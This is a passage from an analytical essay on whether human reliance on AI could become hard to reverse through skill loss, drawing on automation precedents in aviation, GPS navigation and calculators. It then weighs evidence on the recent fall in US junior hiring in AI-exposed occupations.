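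A prisoner's dilemma doesn't by itself produce hysteresis. If a regulator made checking compulsory, both consultants could resume it the next day, as long as they still knew how. But Hila adds that heavy delegation may erode people's ability to judge AI output, in which case the rule would come too late. Hila also describes two better outcomes. A minority of careful users may persist if colleagues talk openly about how they use AI and hold each other to standards, or institutions may require audits and records of where information came from. Hila offers no data on how likely any of these outcomes is.

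### Where the models may be wrong

Very little evidence supports the tipping points themselves. Park and colleagues say that current evidence "supports the model's parameters (decay rates) but not its structural predictions". Even the support for the decay rates is weak, because they fitted each one to a single result from a study of students, doctors, drivers or pilots. They also fitted their equations to school mathematics scores in 15 countries. The fit was good, but they used internet access as a stand-in for delegation and their data end in 2022, so the result is only weak evidence about language models. Lambiotte doesn't calibrate the model against data. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, find a tipping point in a different kind of model, but they say that irreversible decline caused by AI "remains a modeling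 hypothesis and an open empirical question".

The results also depend on how far skill falls, and in the main example from Frigerio and colleagues it falls to zero. If AI users kept half of their skill, the return threshold would rise from about 0.325 to about 0.79, and most of the hysteresis would disappear. An experienced accountant who used AI for five years would probably be slow and rusty without it, but it's hard to believe they would be no better than someone who had never studied accounting. Someone who used AI from the start might be no better, but that would be because they never acquired the skill, a problem that economic models of apprenticeship address more directly.

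The people in the population models copy whoever earns more without considering whether they could do the same, so someone who has lost their skill may copy an expert and then earn almost nothing. Real workers and managers can look ahead, so they might keep practising a skill they expect to need, or accept a few bad months to get it back. They might also decide that practising isn't worth it.

Another limitation is that these populations are closed. A firm whose staff can no longer draft contracts can hire someone from a firm that kept the skill instead of waiting for its own staff to relearn it. This works badly if most firms have become dependent, which is one reason a firm's ability to return doesn't guarantee that a whole industry can.

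Most of the models also assume that a skilled person gets no more out of AI than an unskilled one. This is doubtful for tasks like legal drafting, where an expert can ask better questions and catch mistakes. When Lambiotte lets each unit of skill add 0.4 to the value of working with AI, in a version that also includes crowding and random switching, the range with two stable states shrinks from 0.24 to 0.05. Since most firms still use AI to help with tasks rather than take them over, skill may often complement AI, which is probably the best reason to expect less hysteresis than the basic models predict.

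Current adoption doesn't look much like either stable state in the basic models, where almost everyone or almost nobody uses AI for a given task. Bick and colleagues found partial use for many tasks and near-universal use for none. Adoption may still be rising, people may differ in ways the models leave out, or crowding and complementary skill may produce a stable mixture.

Hysteresis would have no visible effect if AI only got better and cheaper, because its benefit would never fall to the return threshold. At tasks where AI already does better than experts for less money, its benefit is above 1, so the models predict that everyone will adopt it, and few people would want to go back. Lost skill starts to matter when prices rise, access ends or quality falls. Suppose the benefit drops from 1.2 to 0.6 in Lambiotte's basic model. People who had kept their skill would return to unaided work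 and earn 1, while people who had lost it would stay with AI and earn 0.6. If access ended completely, everyone would have to return, and their losses would depend on how long they took to relearn.

### How to test for hysteresis

The models make predictions that researchers could check:

| What happens | If there is hysteresis | If there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar groups face the same price and quality of AI, but one used it heavily in the past | The group with the history goes on using it more | Both groups end up using it about equally |
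| A long discount or free trial ends | Many people who joined because of it stay | Use returns to its earlier level |
| AI gradually improves | Unaided skill drops suddenly at some point | Unaided skill changes gradually |
| Equally skilled people start with different levels of reliance | Their skill and reliance move further apart | Their skill and reliance converge |
| People lose access and later regain it | Those who had time to relearn use AI less than before | They soon use it as much as before |

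Comparing two groups is the most direct test, but groups that adopted AI early probably differ in other ways. Discounts offer a better test if a vendor gives them to randomly chosen customers and varies their length. Lambiotte's model predicts that short discounts will have little lasting effect, but that most people will stay after discounts longer than a critical length.

All of these tests require measuring people's unaided skill as well as their use of AI. Researchers can't measure that skill just by looking at the work people choose to do without AI, because people probably choose the tasks they are best at. Huang and Vishnoi suggest randomly selecting some tasks for people to do unaided. Frigerio and colleagues point out that even a single survey could test their skill equation, since it implies a fixed relationship between the spread of skills in a population and the gap between AI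 users and everyone else.

Some people keep paying for AI after a discount ends because they can no longer do the work alone, and others because they have learned to use it well. Measuring skill also distinguishes these groups, since only the first would do badly unaided on tasks they once did easily.

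## Autopilot, satellite navigation and calculators as precedents

Mathematical models can show how reliance on AI might become hard to reverse, but older technologies provide evidence of what happens in practice when people hand skilled work to machines. Airline pilots leave most of their flying to automatic systems, drivers follow directions from satellite navigation, and schoolchildren have had pocket calculators since the 1970s. Each time, critics worried that users would lose their skills. The worry was best founded in aviation, where regulators also did the most to address it.

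### Pilots and the autopilot

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) warns about operators who lose practice, drawing mostly on examples from industrial plants. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level with a few smooth adjustments, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may overshoot too. Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. They then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

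The problem may also appear late. Bainbridge described a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later supervisors would lack that experience.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in aircraft with navigation computers. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and graded the pilots' performance.

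The 16 pilots' hand-flying held up well, although only two said they sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off. While arriving at the airport, they missed an assigned speed on 4 of 48 occasions with the autopilot on and on 7 of 48 when flying entirely by hand. They did worst with only some of the automation on. While climbing away from an abandoned landing, they missed the assigned speed 12 times out of 32 when they steered by hand but left the throttle to the computer, and only twice when they controlled both.

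The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. They had to navigate by older radio beacons, without the computer that follows the planned route and shows the aircraft on a map. All but one could tune a beacon correctly, so they still knew how the equipment worked. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on their charts, three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made no error of this kind.

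The researchers then blocked the simulated airspeed sensors, after disabling the system that would normally announce the fault. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but 15 of them followed the false reading until they got a warning of a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. Half the pilots resolved the problem after at most two warnings, while the others got between four and 13.

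These results don't measure decline, because nobody had tested the same pilots before they spent years flying with automation. Park and colleagues nevertheless interpret the pilots' 38% failure rate as a drop in skill of about 38%, reasoning that the pilots had once mastered these tasks. That assumes almost all of them would have passed the same test earlier in their careers. A working group of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, cites the study to support the claim that cognitive skills "erode quickly", but a single test of veteran pilots can't show how quickly skills erode.

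Studies that follow people over a period without practice give better evidence on timing. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained until they were proficient and then stopped flying for four months. Afterwards, they could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they were much worse at remembering procedures, doing mental calculations and picturing where the aircraft was.

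Volz (2018), in *Cognitive skill degradation*, tested whether using an automatic aid maintains manual skill. Participants planned a flight by hand, did three more planning sessions at two-week intervals, and then planned another by hand. In the three middle sessions, one group worked by hand, another used the automatic aid, and a third alternated between the two. The published version, *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning* (2020), reports that performance fell most in the group that had used only the aid and least in the group that had worked by hand. Watching a computer calculate fuel and time evidently didn't keep people good at doing it themselves. Flight planning is closer to office work than steering an aircraft is, and the decline took only about two months.

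Some people who supervise a machine keep thinking about the task, though. Casner and colleagues asked their pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the navigation computer was available and 5% when it wasn't. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed indicator failed. With 16 pilots, these correlations are rough, and weaker pilots may daydream more. But they suggest that two people can use the same automation equally often and keep very different amounts of skill.

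Blocked airspeed sensors had already caused a disaster outside the simulator in June 2009, when ice blocked those of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the Airbus stalled, and the crew never recovered from the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, and all 228 people on board died. France's accident investigators, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. So the crew seem to have lacked a skill they were never taught, rather than lost one through disuse. Automation made this gap in their training easy to overlook because the autopilot normally did the flying at high altitude.

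Volz cites research that credits cockpit automation with fewer errors and safer flights, so none of this means airlines should have kept pilots flying by hand. The difficulty is keeping that benefit while making sure someone can still cope on the rare occasions when the automation fails.

### Guidance, rules and required practice

US regulators began with advice. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert, encouraged airlines to promote flying by hand where appropriate. According to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*, the FAA had found "an increase in manual handling errors" in its flight data. Werfelman's *Maintaining Manual Skills* (2017) describes a second alert, which urged airlines to encourage manual flying both in training and on ordinary flights. The FAA listed the study by Casner and colleagues as related guidance. The FAA's *Flightpath Management*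 (2022) then included manual flying in a longer set of recommended practices, alongside managing and monitoring automated systems.

European regulators have also relied on persuasion. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), updates advice first issued in 2013, and its recommendations still aren't mandatory.

It isn't clear that the advice has made pilots better. The FAA's *SAFO Survey for Training* is a plan for a 20-minute questionnaire, with 324 expected responses, about what airlines and other operators did after the 2017 alert. Since the FAA has to ask whether anyone followed its advice, it presumably doesn't know whether the advice worked. Airlines have reasons to ignore the advice, since an autopilot usually flies more smoothly and a pilot who makes a mistake while practising may have to explain it.

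Aviation also has binding rules on practice. Casner and colleagues point out that pilots who haven't flown for six months lose the right to fly by instruments alone, but can go almost two years before losing the right to fly in clear weather without passengers. The shorter limit reflects early research on how quickly the thinking skills used in flying fade. Since 2019, US rules have also required airline pilots to use a simulator to practise hand-flown departures and arrivals, stalls, and flying without reliable airspeed. Congress had demanded better stall training after a Colgan Air crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in 2009.

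Required practice can fail to improve the skill people need. Seven of the 16 pilots in the 747 simulator said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others on any of the three instrument faults. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which pilots learn without getting better at diagnosis. Bainbridge had foreseen this problem. She thought training should teach general strategies because unknown faults cannot be simulated, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for their intelligence.

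Her simplest remedy was to let operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on simulators where that was impractical. Some operators seem to have wanted manual control. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be there at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

In Park and colleagues' simulations, occasional AI failures leave people with 2.7 times as much capability, because they have to do the work themselves when the AI is down. Making a system fail on purpose would be a mistake, however, since Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting it. Scheduled practice gives people the same exercise without undermining their trust in the system, and lets them make mistakes when little depends on the result.

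### Drivers and satellite navigation

The evidence that satellite navigation harms spatial memory is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35. The drivers estimated their lifetime hours of GPS use and then navigated two virtual mazes without it. In one, they learned which paths contained an object. They then saw the same paths from a different angle, which favoured drivers who had memorised where the objects lay relative to the landmarks over those who had memorised left and right turns.

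Drivers with more GPS experience did slightly worse on some measures. Lifetime GPS use had a correlation of −0.26 with noticing landmarks and −0.22 with drawing a map of the maze, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Six of the 11 measures showed no clear relationship with lifetime GPS use.

An unplanned follow-up retested 13 of the 50 drivers about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on the second trial of the test with altered viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.68. But the correlation was near zero (0.05) on the first trial, and the correlation of −0.15 for the two trials combined could easily be chance. The heavier GPS users also showed steeper declines in map drawing, so the follow-up provides some evidence of skill loss, but 13 drivers are a very small basis for saying how fast people lose a skill.

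Park and colleagues used the −0.68 correlation between GPS use and change in navigation skill to set the rate at which skill fades in their model, reading it as a decline of roughly 30%. But a correlation measures only how closely the two went together, so it can't show how much skill people lost. It could have been just as strong if the heaviest users had lost only 2% of their skill.

People with a poor sense of direction might also use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule this out by asking the drivers to rate their own sense of direction, and the ratings had no relationship with hours of GPS use. But the ratings also had no significant relationship with any measure from the map-drawing maze, and in the other maze people who thought they had a good sense of direction did *worse* on the altered viewpoints. The self-ratings are therefore too unreliable to rule out this possibility.

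Larger studies since then have found weaker effects. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and combined the results of 18. GPS use correlated at −0.18 with knowledge of the environment and −0.25 with self-rated sense of direction, but had no significant relationship with wayfinding (choosing and following a route). The review rated 69% of the studies as having a moderate to high risk of bias. Many of the experiments also tested what people remembered about a place they had just crossed with GPS. Someone who follows GPS directions through an unfamiliar town will learn little about it, but may be just as good at finding their way around the next one unaided.

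In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (2024), Yavuz, He and colleagues had more than 800 Americans steer a boat around a virtual world in a mobile game, where performance predicts wayfinding in real places. They measured reliance on GPS with almost the same questionnaire as Dahmani and Bohbot, and found no significant relationship between reliance and how directly people reached their goals. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025), healthy older people who depended more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower, but did no worse on objective tests. The researchers suggest that confidence determines how much people use GPS, which would mean that part of the association comes from less confident people using GPS more, rather than from GPS weakening their sense of direction.

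The loss wouldn't matter much to most drivers, who can read road signs, ask someone or arrive late if the phone dies. It matters more where getting lost is dangerous. USC Dornsife's *Yes, GPS apps make you worse at navigating* describes how Inuit travellers find their way across featureless snow by the wind and the shape of the drifts. A hunter who never learned this could die if the GPS failed far from home. Better design might help such users keep some of the skill, since *Get the unbalance right* (2026) cites evidence that navigation aids which encourage people to learn a map can preserve spatial memory.

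Some professional navigators, unlike drivers, must pass a licensing exam in finding their way without satellite navigation. The US Naval Academy dropped its full course in celestial navigation in the late 1990s, then brought the subject back in 2015 because of worries about GPS jamming and hacking. American merchant officers kept learning it throughout because the Coast Guard tests them on it before licensing them for ocean voyages. Luckily for the Navy, other people had kept the skill alive, so it could restore a basic version in a few hours of teaching with existing books and instructors.

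### Calculators in schools

Most of the research on calculators is about children, and the danger was that they would fail to acquire skills, rather than lose skills they already had.

*Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) combined the findings of 79 research reports. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching kept their paper-and-pencil skills in almost every grade, and average pupils' skills often improved. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average pupils.

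In a 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies, Ellington found that pupils got better at computation and problem solving when calculators were part of both teaching and testing. When pupils took the test without calculators, the results were mixed, but calculator use didn't hinder their skills.

Better scores on tests taken with calculators are weak evidence about dependence, because those tests measure what pupils can do with help. Pupils mostly did fine on tests without calculators, which is reassuring because those tests measure whether they can work unaided. But these pupils used calculators "alongside ordinary teaching" and still did plenty of arithmetic by hand. The research supports giving pupils calculators while continuing to teach long division, but it doesn't show what would happen if schools stopped teaching it.

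National test scores don't settle whether calculators are safe either. Park and colleagues tracked internet access, not calculator use, but concluded that calculators are safe because mathematics scores across rich countries fell by only 5.6% over two decades.

Exams give schools a reason to keep teaching mental and written arithmetic. In England, pupils cannot use calculators in one of the three papers of the mathematics exam they take at 16. This is a form of mandated practice, because pupils have to prepare for that paper. Taxpayers fund the lessons, and many pupils practise reluctantly.

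Exam boards can also stop requiring students to calculate without a calculator. The SAT, which many American universities use for admissions, had a no-calculator math section from 2016. The College Board dropped it when the test moved onto computers, and since 2024 American students have been able to use a calculator for every math question. This may be sensible, since calculators are cheap and almost never wrong, and every phone has one. But schools that teach to the test now have less reason to maintain the skill, even though no one has shown that it has become useless.

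### Who kept a fallback, and why

| | Airline pilots | Drivers | Naval officers | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened to unaided skill? | Hand-flying mostly survived; navigation and diagnosis probably declined | At most a small decline | The Academy largely stopped teaching it | Mostly survived alongside ordinary teaching |
| Did a loss matter? | Yes, when automation failed in flight | Rarely | Potentially, in a war | Little, once pupils understood the basics |
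| Who paid for a fallback? | Airlines, and passengers through fares | Hardly anyone | The Navy | Taxpayers and pupils |
| What made them pay? | Crashes and licensing rules | Nothing | Fear of jamming and hacking | Exams |

Where a fallback survived, someone usually had the authority to require it. Individual pilots and pupils get little immediate benefit from practising something a machine does well, so many wouldn't do it voluntarily. None of the 16 pilots in the simulator practised navigating by radio beacon, even though all had learned it thoroughly in training.

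None of these cases has been shown to be self-reinforcing. Automation probably made pilots worse at flying without it, which is the first part of the test, but there is much less evidence that lower ability then led to more use. Airlines choose their cockpit equipment, and pilots use the autopilot because it works well and their procedures often call for it. The best hint of a feedback loop comes from drivers. Those in Montreal who felt most dependent on GPS also rated their sense of direction lower, and the older drivers showed a similar pattern. Low confidence may well make people use GPS more, but the objective tests give little reason to think that GPS caused the low confidence.

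The cost of returning to unaided work also varied. A driver can buy a paper map, whereas an airline has to pay for simulator time and take pilots off the schedule. This still costs much less than training a new pilot, and nobody has shown that it costs more than keeping pilots in practice all along. In Lambiotte's model, the speed of relearning determines whether people can return to unaided work, yet researchers studying these technologies have mostly ignored it. Lambiotte adds that studies of earlier tools often measured how well people learned or performed while using them, but more rarely whether they lost existing skills.

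### How far the comparison extends to language models

The aviation research probably transfers best to cases where a person supervises a language model's reasoning. Pilots kept their manual flying skills but had more trouble working out what was happening and what to do next. Similarly, a lawyer who reviews a model's drafts may get worse at noticing missing clauses. The flight-planning experiment also gives reason to doubt that reviewing drafts is enough practice to prevent this.

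The comparison with autopilot overstates the danger of language models in one respect. The crew of Flight 447 had minutes to understand what was wrong and no chance to stop and look it up, whereas most office work can wait a day. If a model fails, a firm can try another vendor, phone a retired colleague or miss a deadline, so weakened skills are less likely to lead to disaster.

Autopilots, satellite navigation and calculators each took over a narrow set of tasks. A regulator can list the manoeuvres that a pilot must be able to fly by hand, and an exam board can choose which sums to set. Such a list is much harder to write for a marketing manager who uses a language model to research competitors, analyse survey results, plan a campaign and write to clients. Practising one of these tasks may not help much with the others. Whoever decides which skills to keep may also have to revise that decision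 when the next model comes out.

Aviation also had time to adapt. Flight management computers entered airliners in the early 1980s, and the FAA issued its alert about manual flying some thirty years later. Many pilots in that period had learned on older aircraft, so the industry could rely on their skills while it decided how to respond. AI use rose markedly within a single year in the Census figures, so employers may not have decades in which experienced staff can cover for gaps in newer colleagues' skills.

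Most office workers have no regulator like the FAA. Copywriters and data analysts don't need a licence, so no agency can suspend them for failing to write or analyse unaided every six months. Licensing bodies in law, medicine and accounting could require unaided practice. The usual bar exam tests lawyers only once, at the start of their careers, so it offers little protection against skills fading twenty years later. Employers and professional associations could set their own rules, but a firm that pays for practice will have higher costs than rivals that don't.

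It also helped that air crashes are hard to miss. Investigators recover the flight recorders, publish what went wrong and recommend changes, and the public demands action. A firm that overlooks a tax deduction because its accountants no longer question the model's work may never find out, and if it does, it has no duty to tell other firms. Bainbridge thought the most successful automatic systems might need the most operator training, because they give operators so little practice. A manager whose model almost never fails is likely to conclude the opposite and cut the training budget.

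The largest difference between these precedents and language models is in who does the junior work. Cockpit automation eliminated some jobs, including the flight engineer's, but US airliners still carry two pilots, and the junior one spends years flying beside a captain and sharing the decisions. Schools also kept their pupils after calculators arrived. A language model, however, can do the research, first drafts and simple code through which many professionals learned their trade. An airline that wants its crews to fly by hand more often can tell them to switch off the autopilot on a clear day. A law firm needs to still be hiring trainees before it can give them similar practice, such as drafting contracts unaided.

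## The decline in junior hiring and how much of it is due to AI

Since 2023, US employers have hired fewer people in their early twenties for jobs such as programming, bookkeeping and customer service. Language models can do much of this work, but they arrived while interest rates were rising, technology companies were correcting for pandemic overhiring, and offices were adapting to remote work. Economists therefore disagree about how much of the decline AI caused, and they also disagree about how large the decline is.

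### How the 19% figure works

The best-known evidence comes from the records of ADP, a payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to follow a fixed set of firms month by month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, those firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The study first came out in August 2025, and the August 2026 revision adds almost a year of data and changes the main measure.

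The researchers sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work language models can do or speed up. Their main exposure ratings come from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who used GPT-4 to judge each occupation's tasks. Software developers, bank tellers and receptionists rank high, while cleaners and manual labourers rank low.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%. In the other three groups, it rose by about 10%. So for every 1,000 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 890 at the end. If exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, there would have been 1,100. The shortfall of 210 is 19% of 1,100:

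$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 0.19$$

Nearly half of this shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of exposed junior jobs disappeared. The same calculation gave 15% with data up to July 2025, so the gap has widened by four percentage points in eleven months. Older workers have had no similar shortfall. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

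Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13% and then 16%. These figures do not form a trend with the 19%, because they came from a statistical model that compares more and less exposed young workers at the same firm. If a bank stops hiring altogether because its profits have fallen, that model excludes the freeze from the estimated effect of AI exposure. The 19% figure is not adjusted in this way, so it can validly be compared only with the 15% figure.

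The change of measure also makes it harder to see that the adjusted estimates have become less stable. After the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations, the within-firm decline was about 7% for the most exposed young workers and 11% for the next group. When they applied the original study's stricter rules about which firms to include, the figure for the most exposed group dropped to about 5%, which could easily be due to chance. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen concede in their summary for general readers, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that this "raises legitimate questions" about AI's role.

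### Fewer hires, not more layoffs

Since 2022, hiring rates for young workers have diverged between the occupations most and least exposed to AI, and this accounts for the gap in their employment. The rate at which workers quit or are dismissed has fallen at all ages over the same period. Among young workers, it has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

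Swedish employers seem to have done the same. ProMarket describes a study in which the drop in hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds was about four times as large as the change in departures. Swedish law makes it hard to dismiss established staff, so employers there might be expected to cut hiring first. The similar US pattern is more informative because US employers can lay people off more easily. In California, however, Hyman and colleagues (2026) found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

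None of this has produced visible job losses across the economy. Total employment at the ADP firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. These totals can't rule out a large effect on beginners, who are too few to change them much. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed occupation groups. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing young workers would be only about 1% of the sample's workforce.

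Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that pay had hardly changed either, with little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed jobs, though their data exclude bonuses and shares. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found almost the opposite, with slower wage growth in exposed occupations and no detectable effect on employment. The employment result covers whole occupations, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with a decline among beginners. The wage results are harder to reconcile. Edlich and Slok found the largest effects among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter of workers, which is surprising if language models are the cause.

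### Reasons to suspect AI

The strongest evidence that AI is involved comes from comparing occupations by how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this using Anthropic's measures of automation and augmentation in Claude conversations. In occupations where the automated share of conversations was one standard deviation higher, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25 and about four points lower for those aged 26 to 30. For workers over 40, the difference was less than one point.

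More collaborative use had no clear relationship with employment among young workers and a slightly positive one among workers over 40. It is hard to see why higher interest rates would mainly hurt beginners in occupations where people delegate work to Claude.

The geographic pattern is also consistent with an effect of AI. Employment of young people in the most exposed group fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most relative to the size of their labour force, and it fell least in the states that use it least. But states with high Claude use probably also have many technology companies, which had other reasons to stop hiring.

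One explanation is that language models are good at what universities teach and bad at what people learn on the job. Much of what universities teach is in textbooks and manuals, and hence in the models' training data. What people learn on the job is largely tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people mostly pick up by working beside someone who has it. An experienced accountant knows which clients tend to forget about a second property, but a new graduate knows mainly the tax rules, which a model can also supply.

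Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment grew more slowly for young people in jobs that rely on written knowledge, and faster for older workers in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the result for older workers holds up after controlling for education, so the slower growth for young people may just reflect a worse job market for graduates in general.

### Rival explanations

The share of US jobs standing vacant peaked at 7.5% in March 2022, according to figures in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026). That was eight months before ChatGPT came out, and the month US interest rates started rising. A widely shared chart described in Lodefalk (2026) seems to link the fall in job openings to ChatGPT because it starts in November 2022. It shows US share prices rising by more than 70% from then while job openings fall by more than 30%, but it leaves out the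 earlier decline in openings.

Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that interest rates explain the decline in junior hiring. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, so firms expand less and need fewer trainees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap between the most and least exposed young workers almost unchanged, at 18 percentage points.

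That reply is weaker than it looks because the sensitivity measure comes from interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods, so it may miss what the 2022 increases did to banks and software companies. Leaving out technology firms makes only a small difference, which supports the reply. The most persuasive reply is that the gap kept widening after interest rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

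Young people may also be struggling because few workers are changing jobs. Rodgers and Kassens, in a 2026 analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, argue that this "low-hire, low-fire" market still reflects the business cycle. If a 45-year-old analyst stays in her job, it doesn't open up for a 23-year-old. Occupations exposed to AI might be hit harder because people often enter them straight from university, so their youngest staff are nearly all recent hires. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, where this difference should be much smaller.

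The pandemic complicates things further. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations boomed in 2020, relative to the least exposed, and then fell back. About 13 points of the 30-point fall since the peak reversed the boom, returning exposed occupations to roughly their 2018–19 position by November 2022. The rest of the fall came afterwards, so a return to normal doesn't explain it. A slow decline in demand for junior office workers that began before ChatGPT could, and Frank and colleagues argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) that such jobs were already getting worse.

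Education is the biggest problem for the AI explanation. Exposed occupations employ far more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the 18-point gap shrinks to nine. In a larger set of firms with a shorter history, the gap shrinks from 19 points to six, and the remaining six points could be due to chance.

Whether to adjust for education depends on what the share of graduates represents. If AI replaces the knowledge that graduates bring to their first job, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. If recent graduates are struggling because the pandemic disrupted their studies, failing to adjust wrongly attributes their difficulties to AI. The data can't separate these explanations very well because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any of the least exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sensibly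 treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range.

Remote work is a plausible cause of the decline in junior hiring because beginners are harder to train from a distance. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work removed most of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on the ADP records, but found that the link to AI grew stronger and the link to remote work weakened. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements, and classified juniors by role instead of age. Neither result deserves much confidence, because the answer depends so much on the dataset.

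### A weaker pattern in the national survey

The ADP firms are larger than average and have more staff in exposed occupations, so they may not represent the country. In the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by two percentage points between 2022 and 2024, and the true change could have been zero. In the ADP data, the gap grew by 13 points over a comparable period.

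The two sources give similar results for professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll records. They differ mostly on education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. Part of the difference may come from changes the Census Bureau made to the survey's weights in 2024. Without any weights, the overall gap in the survey is about five points.

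Another possibility is that young people went to work for other kinds of employers. A bookkeeper whom a bank would have hired in 2021 may now work for a hospital. The bank might run short of experienced staff later, but the effect on bookkeeping as a whole would be much smaller, because young people would still be learning to do it.

The estimates for 22- to 25-year-olds vary widely:

| Comparison | Shortfall in exposed jobs |
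|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups against the other three, no adjustment | 19% |
| Most exposed group against least exposed, no adjustment | 18 points |
| The same, among occupations with similar shares of graduates | 9 points |
| The same, also adjusting for interest rates and remote work | 8 points, possibly chance |
| Most exposed group, within the same firm | About 7% |
| Most exposed group against least exposed, national survey, 2022–24 | 2 points, possibly chance |

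AI probably caused some of the decline, because the pattern by age and type of use is hard to explain otherwise. But the lower estimates are as defensible as the 19%, and all of them are based on how exposed an occupation is to AI, not on whether a particular employer uses it.

### Evidence from employers and workers who use AI

A more direct approach is to compare firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't do this because ADP hides the identity of its client firms. The May 2026 version of *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses the résumés of 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm advertised for "GenAI integrators", people who would build generative AI into its operations.

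*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* finds that junior employment fell sharply at firms after they adopted generative AI, mainly because they hired fewer juniors. This is better evidence than a comparison of occupations because it links the decline to firms that were introducing AI, but it doesn't settle the cause. A company that advertises for a GenAI integrator may be reorganising to cut costs, and might have hired fewer juniors anyway. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) list this among the problems with studies of adopters, along with poor measures of adoption and the chance that firms cut back in anticipation of AI.

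By contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked Danish surveys of workers' chatbot use to official employment records and found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. These are good measures of outcomes for existing workers, but a firm can hire fewer graduates without changing its current staff's pay or hours. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before most use of AI agents.

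The Budget Lab at Yale has tracked the US labour market since ChatGPT's release in its series *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, and its 2025 analysis found no widespread decline in exposed jobs. People often cite this against the ADP study, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite it in support of their finding that there is no economy-wide displacement. The two sets of findings conflict less than the headlines suggest, because a problem among people in their early twenties can easily go undetected in an analysis of the whole workforce.

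### The missing white-collar jobs

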